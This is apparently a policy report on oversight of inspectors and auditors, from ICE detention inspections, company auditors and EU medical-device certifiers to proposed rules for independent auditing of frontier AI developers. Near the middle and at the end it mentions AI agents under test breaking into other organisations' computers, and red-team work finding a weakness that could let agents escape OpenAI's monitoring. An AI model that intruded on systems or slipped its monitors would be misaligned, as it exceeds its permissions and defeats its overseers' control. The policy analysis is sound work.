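The public office found about six times as many deficiencies per standard checked. That ratio overstates the difference in thoroughness, because the office concentrated on health, safety and civil rights, where problems may have been more common. Still, the office found more than twice as many deficiencies in total, although it checked fewer than half as many standards.

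Nakamoto's inspectors often accepted what staff told them. They recorded that drivers had the required licences without checking the records. At one facility, an inspector wrote that detainees could reach the inspector general's hotline, but the phones could not dial toll-free numbers. The contract required private interviews, including with people who did not speak English. DHS OIG saw inspectors hold short group conversations in front of guards and choose whom to talk to by first asking who spoke English.

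In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, a contractor cuts costs on whatever the contract doesn't specify, but this contract did specify the interviews. ICE failed to enforce it, and DHS OIG found no evidence that ICE had made any quality-control visits in four years. ICE had also ordered more work than a small team could do in three days, so the weak inspections may be due as much to ICE's demands as to the contractor's incentives.

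About half of each public team consisted of contractors from another company, Creative Corrections, so this was not a clean comparison of public and private employees. The public teams also had fewer standards to check, clearer procedures and supervisors who joined some visits. A government that brought inspection in-house without providing these might gain very little.

The public office had its own failings. It visited each facility only about once every three years, so about three years could pass before anyone checked whether a facility had fixed a fault. In 2015 and 2016, ICE's field offices returned correction plans after only 20 of the 45 public inspections that required one. ICE also granted waivers that excused facilities from some standards, including one on posting emergency plans. Both teams announced their visits, which gave managers time to prepare.

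DHS OIG watched only four inspections in person, two by each team, so the inspections it described may not be typical. The deficiency counts from 29 facilities are stronger evidence.

### More inspections, then fewer

ICE accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations but kept the contractor, Nakamoto. It extended the company's work by $3.7 million, according to Truthout's *Private contractor defends detention inspections deemed useless by ICE staff*, and gave Nakamoto another contract in August 2020. The new contract was worth up to $17.2 million, although ICE did not use all of the contract's options, according to the contract database HigherGov.

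Congress also paid for more public inspections. In 2019 it told the Office of Detention Oversight to inspect most facilities twice a year and provided $6.9 million for the extra cost, according to *ICE inspections plummeted as detentions soared in 2025*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The office had inspected 29 facilities in 2016. In 2024 it made 156 inspections of 78 facilities, according to *Immigration Detention* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

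The office recorded 5,493 deficiencies in 477 inspections over three years, about 11.5 per inspection. Yet facilities passed 238 of the 241 inspections that gave an overall rating. A separate ombudsman's office inspected 33 facilities and found that 31 were violating the standard it was checking. A higher failure rate is expected there because complaints prompted many of the ombudsman's visits, but the contrast also suggests that the overall ratings were a poor guide to particular problems.

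By law, ICE may not keep paying a contractor whose facility fails two inspections in a row. ICE needs detention beds, so this rule gives it a reason not to want facilities to fail, and the inspectors are part of ICE. POGO analyzed 500 inspection reports in *Inside ICE's Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities* and found that six facilities had failed twice in a row since 2022 and that ICE was still using five of them.

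CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year* found that inspectors recorded fewer deficiencies per visit each year after 2019. Repeated visits may have improved the facilities, taught managers what to tidy, or made inspectors more forgiving of people they saw every six months.

In 2025 ICE reversed the reform. It cut inspections to once a year at centres that hold only its own detainees and once every two years at most other jails. Some jails could inspect themselves with help from the office, and others could follow looser rules. CBS News found that at 26 jails that switched to self-inspection or looser standards, the average number of deficiencies recorded per jail fell from 12 to two. Conditions are unlikely to have improved fast enough to explain the drop.

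POGO found that the share of inspections ending in the top rating nearly tripled between 2024 and July 2026. Meanwhile, 33 people died in ICE custody in 2025, the most in over two decades. According to Michigan Public (2026), DHS officials have argued that deaths rose because ICE was holding more people. That explains part of the increase, but CBS News found that the death rate was also the highest since 2020. Deaths depend on detainees' health as well as their care, so the increase alone does not show that the ratings were wrong.

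Inspections by outsiders provide more direct evidence. In July 2025, California's justice department found too few medical staff at the Adelanto detention centre and failures to provide timely treatment, even in emergencies. ICE's inspectors visited about two months later and recorded no violations in medical care. In November 2026, GAO's second *Immigration Detention* report found that ICE had not used its own data to assess how the changes had affected conditions.

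### Inspecting the inspectors

Auditors of American companies used to review one another's work. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Companies still chose and paid their auditors, so the reform tested whether public inspection can improve auditors' work even when they depend on their clients for reappointment.

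Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked for the effect in share prices. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move further on the same surprise in its profits. They estimated

three-day share return = *a* + *b* × earnings surprise,

where the return excludes general market movements and the surprise is the gap between reported earnings and analysts' median forecast. The slope *b* measures how seriously investors take the news. It rose by almost 20% once the board began inspecting a company's auditor. A surprise that used to move the shares by 5% would now move them by about 6%.

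The same law also tightened companies' internal controls, and investors might have demanded better audits after the scandals anyway. Gipper and colleagues had several ways to separate these effects:

- For the large auditors, they used foreign companies listed in America as a comparison, because the board had not yet inspected those companies' auditors.
- The board spread its first inspections of small auditors over three years, so the auditors still waiting could serve as a comparison.
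- The effect was stronger among companies exempt from the main internal-control rule.
- It was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

The staggered timetable is the most convincing of these, since few other reforms would have reached the same auditors in the same order. But the study measures what investors believed about the audits, and they could have been wrong. Two of its authors had held advisory or research posts at the board, though the board did not fund the work.

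Studies of foreign auditors come closer to measuring the audits themselves than studies that rely on investors' opinions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in America, but some governments refused to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. However, countries that kept the board out may have differed in other ways that affect audits.

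American inspections also seem to have helped companies outside the board's reach. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. Audit quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of expecting one. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, also reports better accounts at such companies. American rules on internal controls are unlikely to explain this, because they did not apply to these companies.

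Public review of auditors is expensive, and auditors can game it too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. KPMG, one of the largest auditors, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked the files for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

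### Making auditors move on

Another remedy for reappointment pressure is to limit how long an auditor can serve. Since 2016 the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. America requires only the partner in charge to change, after five years.

Italy has much longer experience of changing the whole audit firm. Its auditors served three-year terms, for at most nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors were less tolerant of aggressive accounting in their last term. This is consistent with reappointment pressure, because an auditor in the final term cannot be reappointed. But auditors also knew the company best by then, so experience could explain some of the improvement.

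A new auditor has to learn the client's business. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that incoming Italian auditors worked more hours in their first year, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than in later years. Frequent rotation would therefore mean more years with an auditor who is still learning.

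Replacing only the partner in charge of an audit keeps more of the firm's knowledge than replacing the whole firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* that auditors in China made clients correct their accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The successor reviews the accounts without having worked on them before, and the departing partner knows that someone else will soon read the files. Rotation may therefore work partly as a back-check, but a weak one, because both partners belong to the same firm and want to keep the client.

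### Fewer certifiers for medical devices

After the PIP breast-implant scandal, the European Union tightened the licensing of the private certifiers that approve medical devices. Each country had licensed its own certifiers, but manufacturers could use one from any country, so one lax national authority could weaken controls everywhere. From 2013, officials from the European Commission and other countries joined national authorities in assessing certifiers. The Commission also told certifiers to make unannounced factory visits, which might have caught PIP, at least once every three years.

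The number of certifiers fell from around 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. A new law then required all of them to apply for a new licence and required manufacturers to produce more clinical evidence. When the law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had new licences. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new law, and certifiers had issued 1,990.

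Hospitals risked losing devices they could have bought for years, because nobody had time to reassess them. In 2023 the European Union moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the law, partly by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The proposal needs agreement from the European Parliament and national governments.

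Stricter licensing clearly reduced the number of certifiers, but that is a poor measure of safety. Some of those that left may have been lax, and others may have been small specialists that could not afford the paperwork. The new law was also not the only cause of the queue, because Britain's departure from the European Union removed British certifiers and the pandemic disrupted factory visits. The shortage should weaken the pressure to please clients in order to be reappointed, since a certifier with a two-year waiting list need not fear losing one, but it also gives certifiers good reason to hurry.

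### Which remedies have support

| Remedy | Best evidence | Strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks together | The Gujarat experiment | Strong on honest reporting, weaker on pollution, and from one place | About $1,300 extra per plant, plus a supply of interchangeable auditors |
| Public review of private overseers | Staggered inspections of company auditors, and comparisons across countries | Fairly strong, but for accounts rather than physical safety | A large permanent inspectorate |
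| Compulsory rotation | Italian and Chinese auditors | Mixed | Lost knowledge and repeated learning |
| Taking inspection back from contractors | Ofsted and American detention | Weak, because methods and workloads changed too | Recruitment, training and supervision |
| Stricter licensing of certifiers | European medical devices | Little evidence on safety | Fewer certifiers and long queues |

Gujarat's experiment provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but evidence from more countries supports public review, which also lets clients choose an overseer with the right expertise. Public review therefore suits industries with too few overseers for random assignment, provided that the public reviewers can see the working files and overseers cannot find out which files the reviewers will pick. The detention inspections suggest that it also matters who employs the reviewers, since ICE's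 own office was much more thorough than the contractor but still hardly ever failed a facility that ICE needed.

Rotation is harder to recommend where it takes years to understand a system. Changing the lead person while keeping the team might preserve some of the benefit and lose less expertise.

A government could learn more from its next reform by copying the audit board's timetable. If it started with a random half of its overseers and measured both halves before and after, the half still waiting would be a fair comparison. This would add only the measurements and a delay for some overseers.

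## Laws and proposals for outside auditing of AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly tested their own models or invited outsiders to do so on agreed terms. In 2026, after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, American lawmakers sped up work on rules for outside assessors. Lawmakers usually call these assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs), meaning private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their systems. Most of the rules let a developer choose and pay its own assessor, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors before the experiment there.

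### The rules so far

The six questions about New York's garages also apply to AI audits. The table below combines who picks the overseer and who pays in one column because the answer to both is nearly always the same.

| Rules | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | Who picks and pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, drawing on existing professional standards | Registered auditors, some with IVO status | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state can strike off auditors, and courts can consider an audit |
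| Illinois, SB 315 | The state, plus the developer's own safety framework | An outside auditor, every year | The developer | State officials, and the public in summary | The state |
| Connecticut's pilot | IVOs that the state approves | Up to five IVOs | The developer, if it wants a certificate | The developer, and a court if someone sues | Courts can give weight to a certificate |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Federal officials and the developer | Licensed IVOs | The developer | Federal officials | Federal officials |
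| EU AI Act, most capable models | The Act and a code of practice | The developer, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The developer for its own tests, the AI Office for official ones | The AI Office | The European Commission, with fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act and European standards bodies | Usually the developer, sometimes a certifier | The developer | The certifier, and national authorities on request | Certifiers and national authorities |
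| White House Accord | The companies | An outside auditor | The company | The company | The company |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The FRONTIER Act reached the House of Representatives in July and will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

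Illinois's bill covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Each developer writes the safety framework it has to follow. The bill lists the subjects a framework must cover, but a developer could still write an undemanding one and pass its audit by following it.

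The federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act dealt with this weakness. An IVO would have judged twice a year whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer was following it. A federal centre would have licensed the IVOs, received their results and referred serious cases to the attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the July bill as keeping both the licensing of IVOs and their reporting to federal overseers. Developers would typically still select and pay the IVOs.

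Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, mostly assess their own compliance. Private certifiers check a smaller group of systems, including AI in many medical devices. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

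Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, and the AI Office can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is the only arrangement in the table in which a public body chooses and pays for outside help. A contractor does not need the developer's approval to keep this work, but it may want other work from the same developer.

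The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and gives nobody a legal remedy if a company hires a weak auditor or ignores a strong one. Six technology companies signed it in September 2026, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI has since named four outside evaluators and presented their work as part of its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

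### California regulates the auditors first

AB 1405 sets rules for auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. From January 2029, nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state, according to Mondaq. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

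Auditors must also refuse work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Wanting to be rehired is a financial interest, so a strict reading would disqualify almost every private auditor. Officials will probably read the rule more loosely. The 12-month limit covers people who have left the developer, but not auditors who hope to work there next.

A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could do this well without finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, much as the auditor at Rana Plaza applied a code that didn't cover the building's structure. IVOs are supposed to fill this gap. They must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI itself, and report every year on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence.

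Developers who volunteer for an audit under SB 813 get a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version of the bill offered much more. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature passed the bill without this presumption. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that SB 813 had failed, which is true only of the earlier version.

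Fewer developers will volunteer for audits that give them so little protection. But if a certificate could defeat lawsuits, it would be valuable enough that developers would be more tempted to corrupt the overseer, as in Tirole's model.

The June version of the bill would have had a seven-member commission, with seats reserved for AI businesses, set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI. The final law instead gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups. This addresses the Chamber's objection and removes the industry's reserved seats, though companies can still try to influence the working groups.

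### California's November report

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought forward some of the laws' deadlines and asked for stronger proposals. The order followed a series of incidents with rogue AI agents and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In response, the Government Operations Agency wrote an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts.

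The report recommends that the state set minimum safety and security standards and require independent oversight of large frontier developers. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously, and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. Developers would have to prove they were complying, and if they could not, a court could stop further development until they did, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* by Wiblin, who supports the plan.

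The burden of proof matters because a developer knows far more about its models than an evaluator does. At Boeing, staff could withhold a worrying simulator result without breaking any rule. A developer that has to demonstrate safety has more reason to share favourable results, so evaluators can learn something when it shares none. But it can still choose which favourable tests to present, so IVOs would need the right to ask for others.

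Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes a report that suggests California consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting AI companies hire them. In Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays the auditors and who selects them. The report does propose funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which assumes that at least some of those payments will continue.

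Other recommendations would give officials more sources of information. Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and contractors and former employees would get the legal protection that whistle-blowing employees already have. At Southern Water and Southern California Edison, regulators learned about the gaming from internal emails or whistle-blowers.

The state could also order an emergency shutdown, or limit how much computing power a company lets AI systems use for AI research. That limit would be a performance target, and companies could meet it by relabelling research as something else. Wiblin warns that the law will need to define AI research in a way that prevents this. English ambulance services could similarly decide which calls counted as urgent.

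None of this was law at the beginning of December. The legislature was due to return on the 7th, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to act on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. His list did not include the limit on AI research. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority. A law passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

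### The case for licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on California's report, has long argued for private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective methods. Governments would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

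Hadfield and Clark wanted to avoid two problems. Officials who do not understand a technology may write detailed rules that are bad or soon go out of date, and companies that write their own rules may ignore the public's interests. A private regulator that specialised in AI could pay for technical staff and change its tests quickly, while elected governments would still decide how much risk was acceptable. This resembles the usual argument for outsourcing inspection, except that the private regulators would also design much of the regulation.

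Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, proposed a voluntary system of private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that met a licensed private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares the system to bank supervision, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813.

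Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to accept oversight voluntarily. If the government could end that protection by revoking the private body's licence, developers would also have some reason to want a body that took its duties seriously. But revoking a licence may be hard. If one body had certified the three largest developers, all three could lose their certifier at once. The European Union faced a similar problem when it relicensed its medical-device certifiers.

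The harder problem for regulatory markets is measuring outcomes. A government could judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by its clients' accident rates, but AI catastrophes may be too rare to use in this way. Suppose the government tolerates one catastrophe for every 1,000 years of a company's operation, and five companies are operating. Even if their regulator lets the risk reach ten times that level, the government should expect a catastrophe only once every 20 years. It cannot wait that long, so it would have to judge the regulator by substitutes such as test results and reported incidents, which companies could game.

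Competition between regulators could also encourage leniency, as it did between Chile's vehicle-inspection stations. An IVO with five possible clients has even more reason than an inspection station to avoid losing one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the private regulators' work, so their proposal still requires officials who know enough about AI to recognise a bad assessment. Bova and colleagues' refundable payments would also require such officials.

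### Choosing and paying the referee

Evaluators already feel the pressure predicted in these objections. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told California senators that the group is "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, made a similar point about evaluators' contracts in the station's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

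Having the state assign auditors would deal with this pressure most directly, but AI evaluators are less interchangeable than Gujarat's audit firms were. OpenAI's four evaluators have different specialities. Goodfire, for instance, analyses models during training, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Random assignment could easily give a job to an organisation that could not do it.

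Officials could pick the most suitable evaluator instead, but evaluators would then have a reason to please officials, and a government that wanted quick approvals could choose an evaluator likely to grant them. The choice would also be politically contentious. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics already attack evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI an extreme danger. A random draw from two or three qualified candidates would at least take the decision away from the developer without giving officials full control over it.

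Pooled funding is easier to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. But pooled funding does little about reappointment pressure if developers still choose their evaluators, because they could replace any they found too strict. Companies can also stop contributing to a voluntary pool after a harsh report.

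Companies could also dominate a central body that they had helped to set up. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of a public regulator, the SEC. Without similar supervision, an AI version would be closer to self-regulation than to independent auditing.

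The Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing certifiers chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money when something goes wrong, even if nobody can prove that it was careless or dishonest. It therefore has a financial incentive to inspect properly, which an auditor paid a flat fee lacks.

Compulsory insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A safety measure that halves the risk for $50 million a year would save the public an expected $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not insist on it. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that expects no claims for several years may be tempted to accept a weak safety plan to win the business. Compulsory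 insurance would probably do more to reduce frequent, moderate harms, where insurers have claims to learn from and can afford to pay them.

Public evaluators would not need a developer's fees, and they could work with classified information that private evaluators are unlikely to see. However, a government may have its own reasons to want a model released. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration has concentrated on winning an AI race with China and on removing regulation it considers burdensome. Federal evaluators working under that policy would be in a similar position to ICE's inspectors, who judged detention centres that their own agency needed.

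Public evaluators would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Changing who pays them would not solve that shortage, although reliable funding might attract more people to the work.

### What the AI companies want

Before any of these laws, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. They published the results in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They described several channels of influence:

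- Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards some problems and away from others.
- Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying.
- Ten mentioned influence over academic research, for example through funding.
- Nine mentioned companies' control over the information that officials receive.
- Seven mentioned the deference that high-status companies and experts receive, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

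The 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study record what informed people believed, and they cannot show how often these methods changed a policy. Industry participation can also improve a law when companies know things that officials don't. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and independent funding for people who work on AI policy.

Events in California the next year were consistent with the experts' fears. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, originally would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's supporters removed that requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots also lost their audit requirements.

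In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, trade associations said that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for either the audits or the auditors. This was a reasonable concern, since a compulsory audit by people with no agreed qualifications could be worthless. But when lawmakers proposed a body to create those standards, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and TechNet, another trade association, opposed it outright. TechNet said a separate Californian system would add to a patchwork of state rules. The objections to the lack of standards and to the body that would create them could both be sincere, but together they would have delayed any audits for years.

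In 2026 the two most prominent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing and a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA is an awkward model because it had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

The companies have a commercial motive of the kind Stigler would have looked for. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe believes that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but says that cheaper rivals threaten their business. Many of those rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate that such models are just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Some rules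 would be harder for open-weight developers to meet. California's report, for example, calls for developers to show that they can shut a model down, which is nearly impossible once other people have copies.

The details of the laws fit this account less well. Illinois's $500 million threshold exempts small competitors, whereas a company trying to keep them out would want a lower one. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also reduce the company's own control, by letting evaluators read its risk reports unredacted and publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality rules. A company that wanted only a favourable certificate would have little reason to propose this.

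Fear of harsher measures is another plausible motive. By November 2026 California was suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, and in a survey that spring about three-quarters of Californians had said the government should require testing of advanced models. An audit requirement that lets the company choose its auditor may look attractive compared with a shutdown order or a large damages award. This would explain why support grew after the incidents, but so would sincere alarm at what the agents had done.

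Industry influence also works through people who move between jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, with 12 others. When Newsom released his own report eight days later, Cuéllar responded as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The overlap makes it harder to find advice that is independent of the companies, but it does not show that the Carnegie report favours Anthropic. Governments would also lose a great deal of expertise if they ignored everyone with such ties.

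Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. That statement does not commit the company to letting the state assign evaluators. A bill that stopped developers from choosing their own evaluators would test their motives better than the laws they have supported so far. They might have good reasons to object, such as the risk of giving an unfamiliar organisation access to a model's code. If security were their real concern, they should be willing to accept an assigned evaluator that had passed a strict security check.

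## How outside auditing of AI has worked so far

Two laws already require outside audits of algorithms, although neither was written for the most capable models. A New York City law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and a European Union law covers the largest online platforms. Frontier developers have mostly given outside evaluators access voluntarily, under contracts that vary by evaluator.

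### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish it, and tell applicants about the tool. According to AI Audits USA, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

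For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use a tool that it covers. The law largely leaves employers to decide whether it covers their tools, and an outsider cannot tell an employer with nothing to audit from one that is ignoring the rules.

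An employer can also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* raises this possibility and mentions legal advice that ignoring the law may be less risky than complying with it. The advice makes some sense, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant who wants to sue. Published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is, even if every auditor is honest.

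New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the city's AI hiring law. The state comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA.

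The comptroller had in effect checked the work of the department, a public overseer with no clients to lose. According to the comptroller's notice, reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it also handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. The department looks like a badly equipped regulator that relied on companies to report themselves. It has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

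### Paying to be audited in Europe

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Every year they must pay an outside firm to audit whether they have met their obligations.

The law requires platforms to assess their algorithms but does not say how. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, studied the rules and the services audit firms were advertising. They warned that traditional auditors might reduce the work to a standard procedure, or spread it across subcontractors with too little time. They wrote before the first audit reports came out, so their warning was a forecast about the industry.

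When auditors have no agreed method, the easiest benchmark to find is the platform's own. An audit against that benchmark could confirm that the platform had followed its procedure for assessing risks without testing whether the procedure was any good. Illinois's bill has a similar weakness, because AI developers would write the safety frameworks that their auditors apply.

The Digital Services Act also lets regulators require a platform to give data to independent academic researchers whom the regulators have vetted and the platform does not pay. These researchers could check some of what the paid auditors report, but Terzis and colleagues thought it unclear whether the researchers would get access to the systems that run the algorithms as well as to data about them.

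### Four days to test a model

Frontier developers have more control over their auditors than the platforms do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outsiders confidential information under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Several contributors worked for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, so they knew these arrangements well but also had an interest in calling for more auditing.

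Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, to the fourth, where they could rule out any serious deception by the company. They judged that the best current audits reach only the first level, and that nobody yet has the technical means to reach the top two.

Evaluators are also short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in the five business days before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14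 days' notice.

A short deadline can help a developer even if nobody asks the evaluator to be lenient, because fewer tests will usually find fewer problems. We know about SecureBio's four days only because evaluators who follow AEF-1 disclose the conditions they worked under. This disclosure lets readers give a clean result less weight when the evaluator had little time.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

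One response to these problems is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI. The two researchers tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, according to the broadcaster CNA. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it gave them never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents escape monitoring for a while. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

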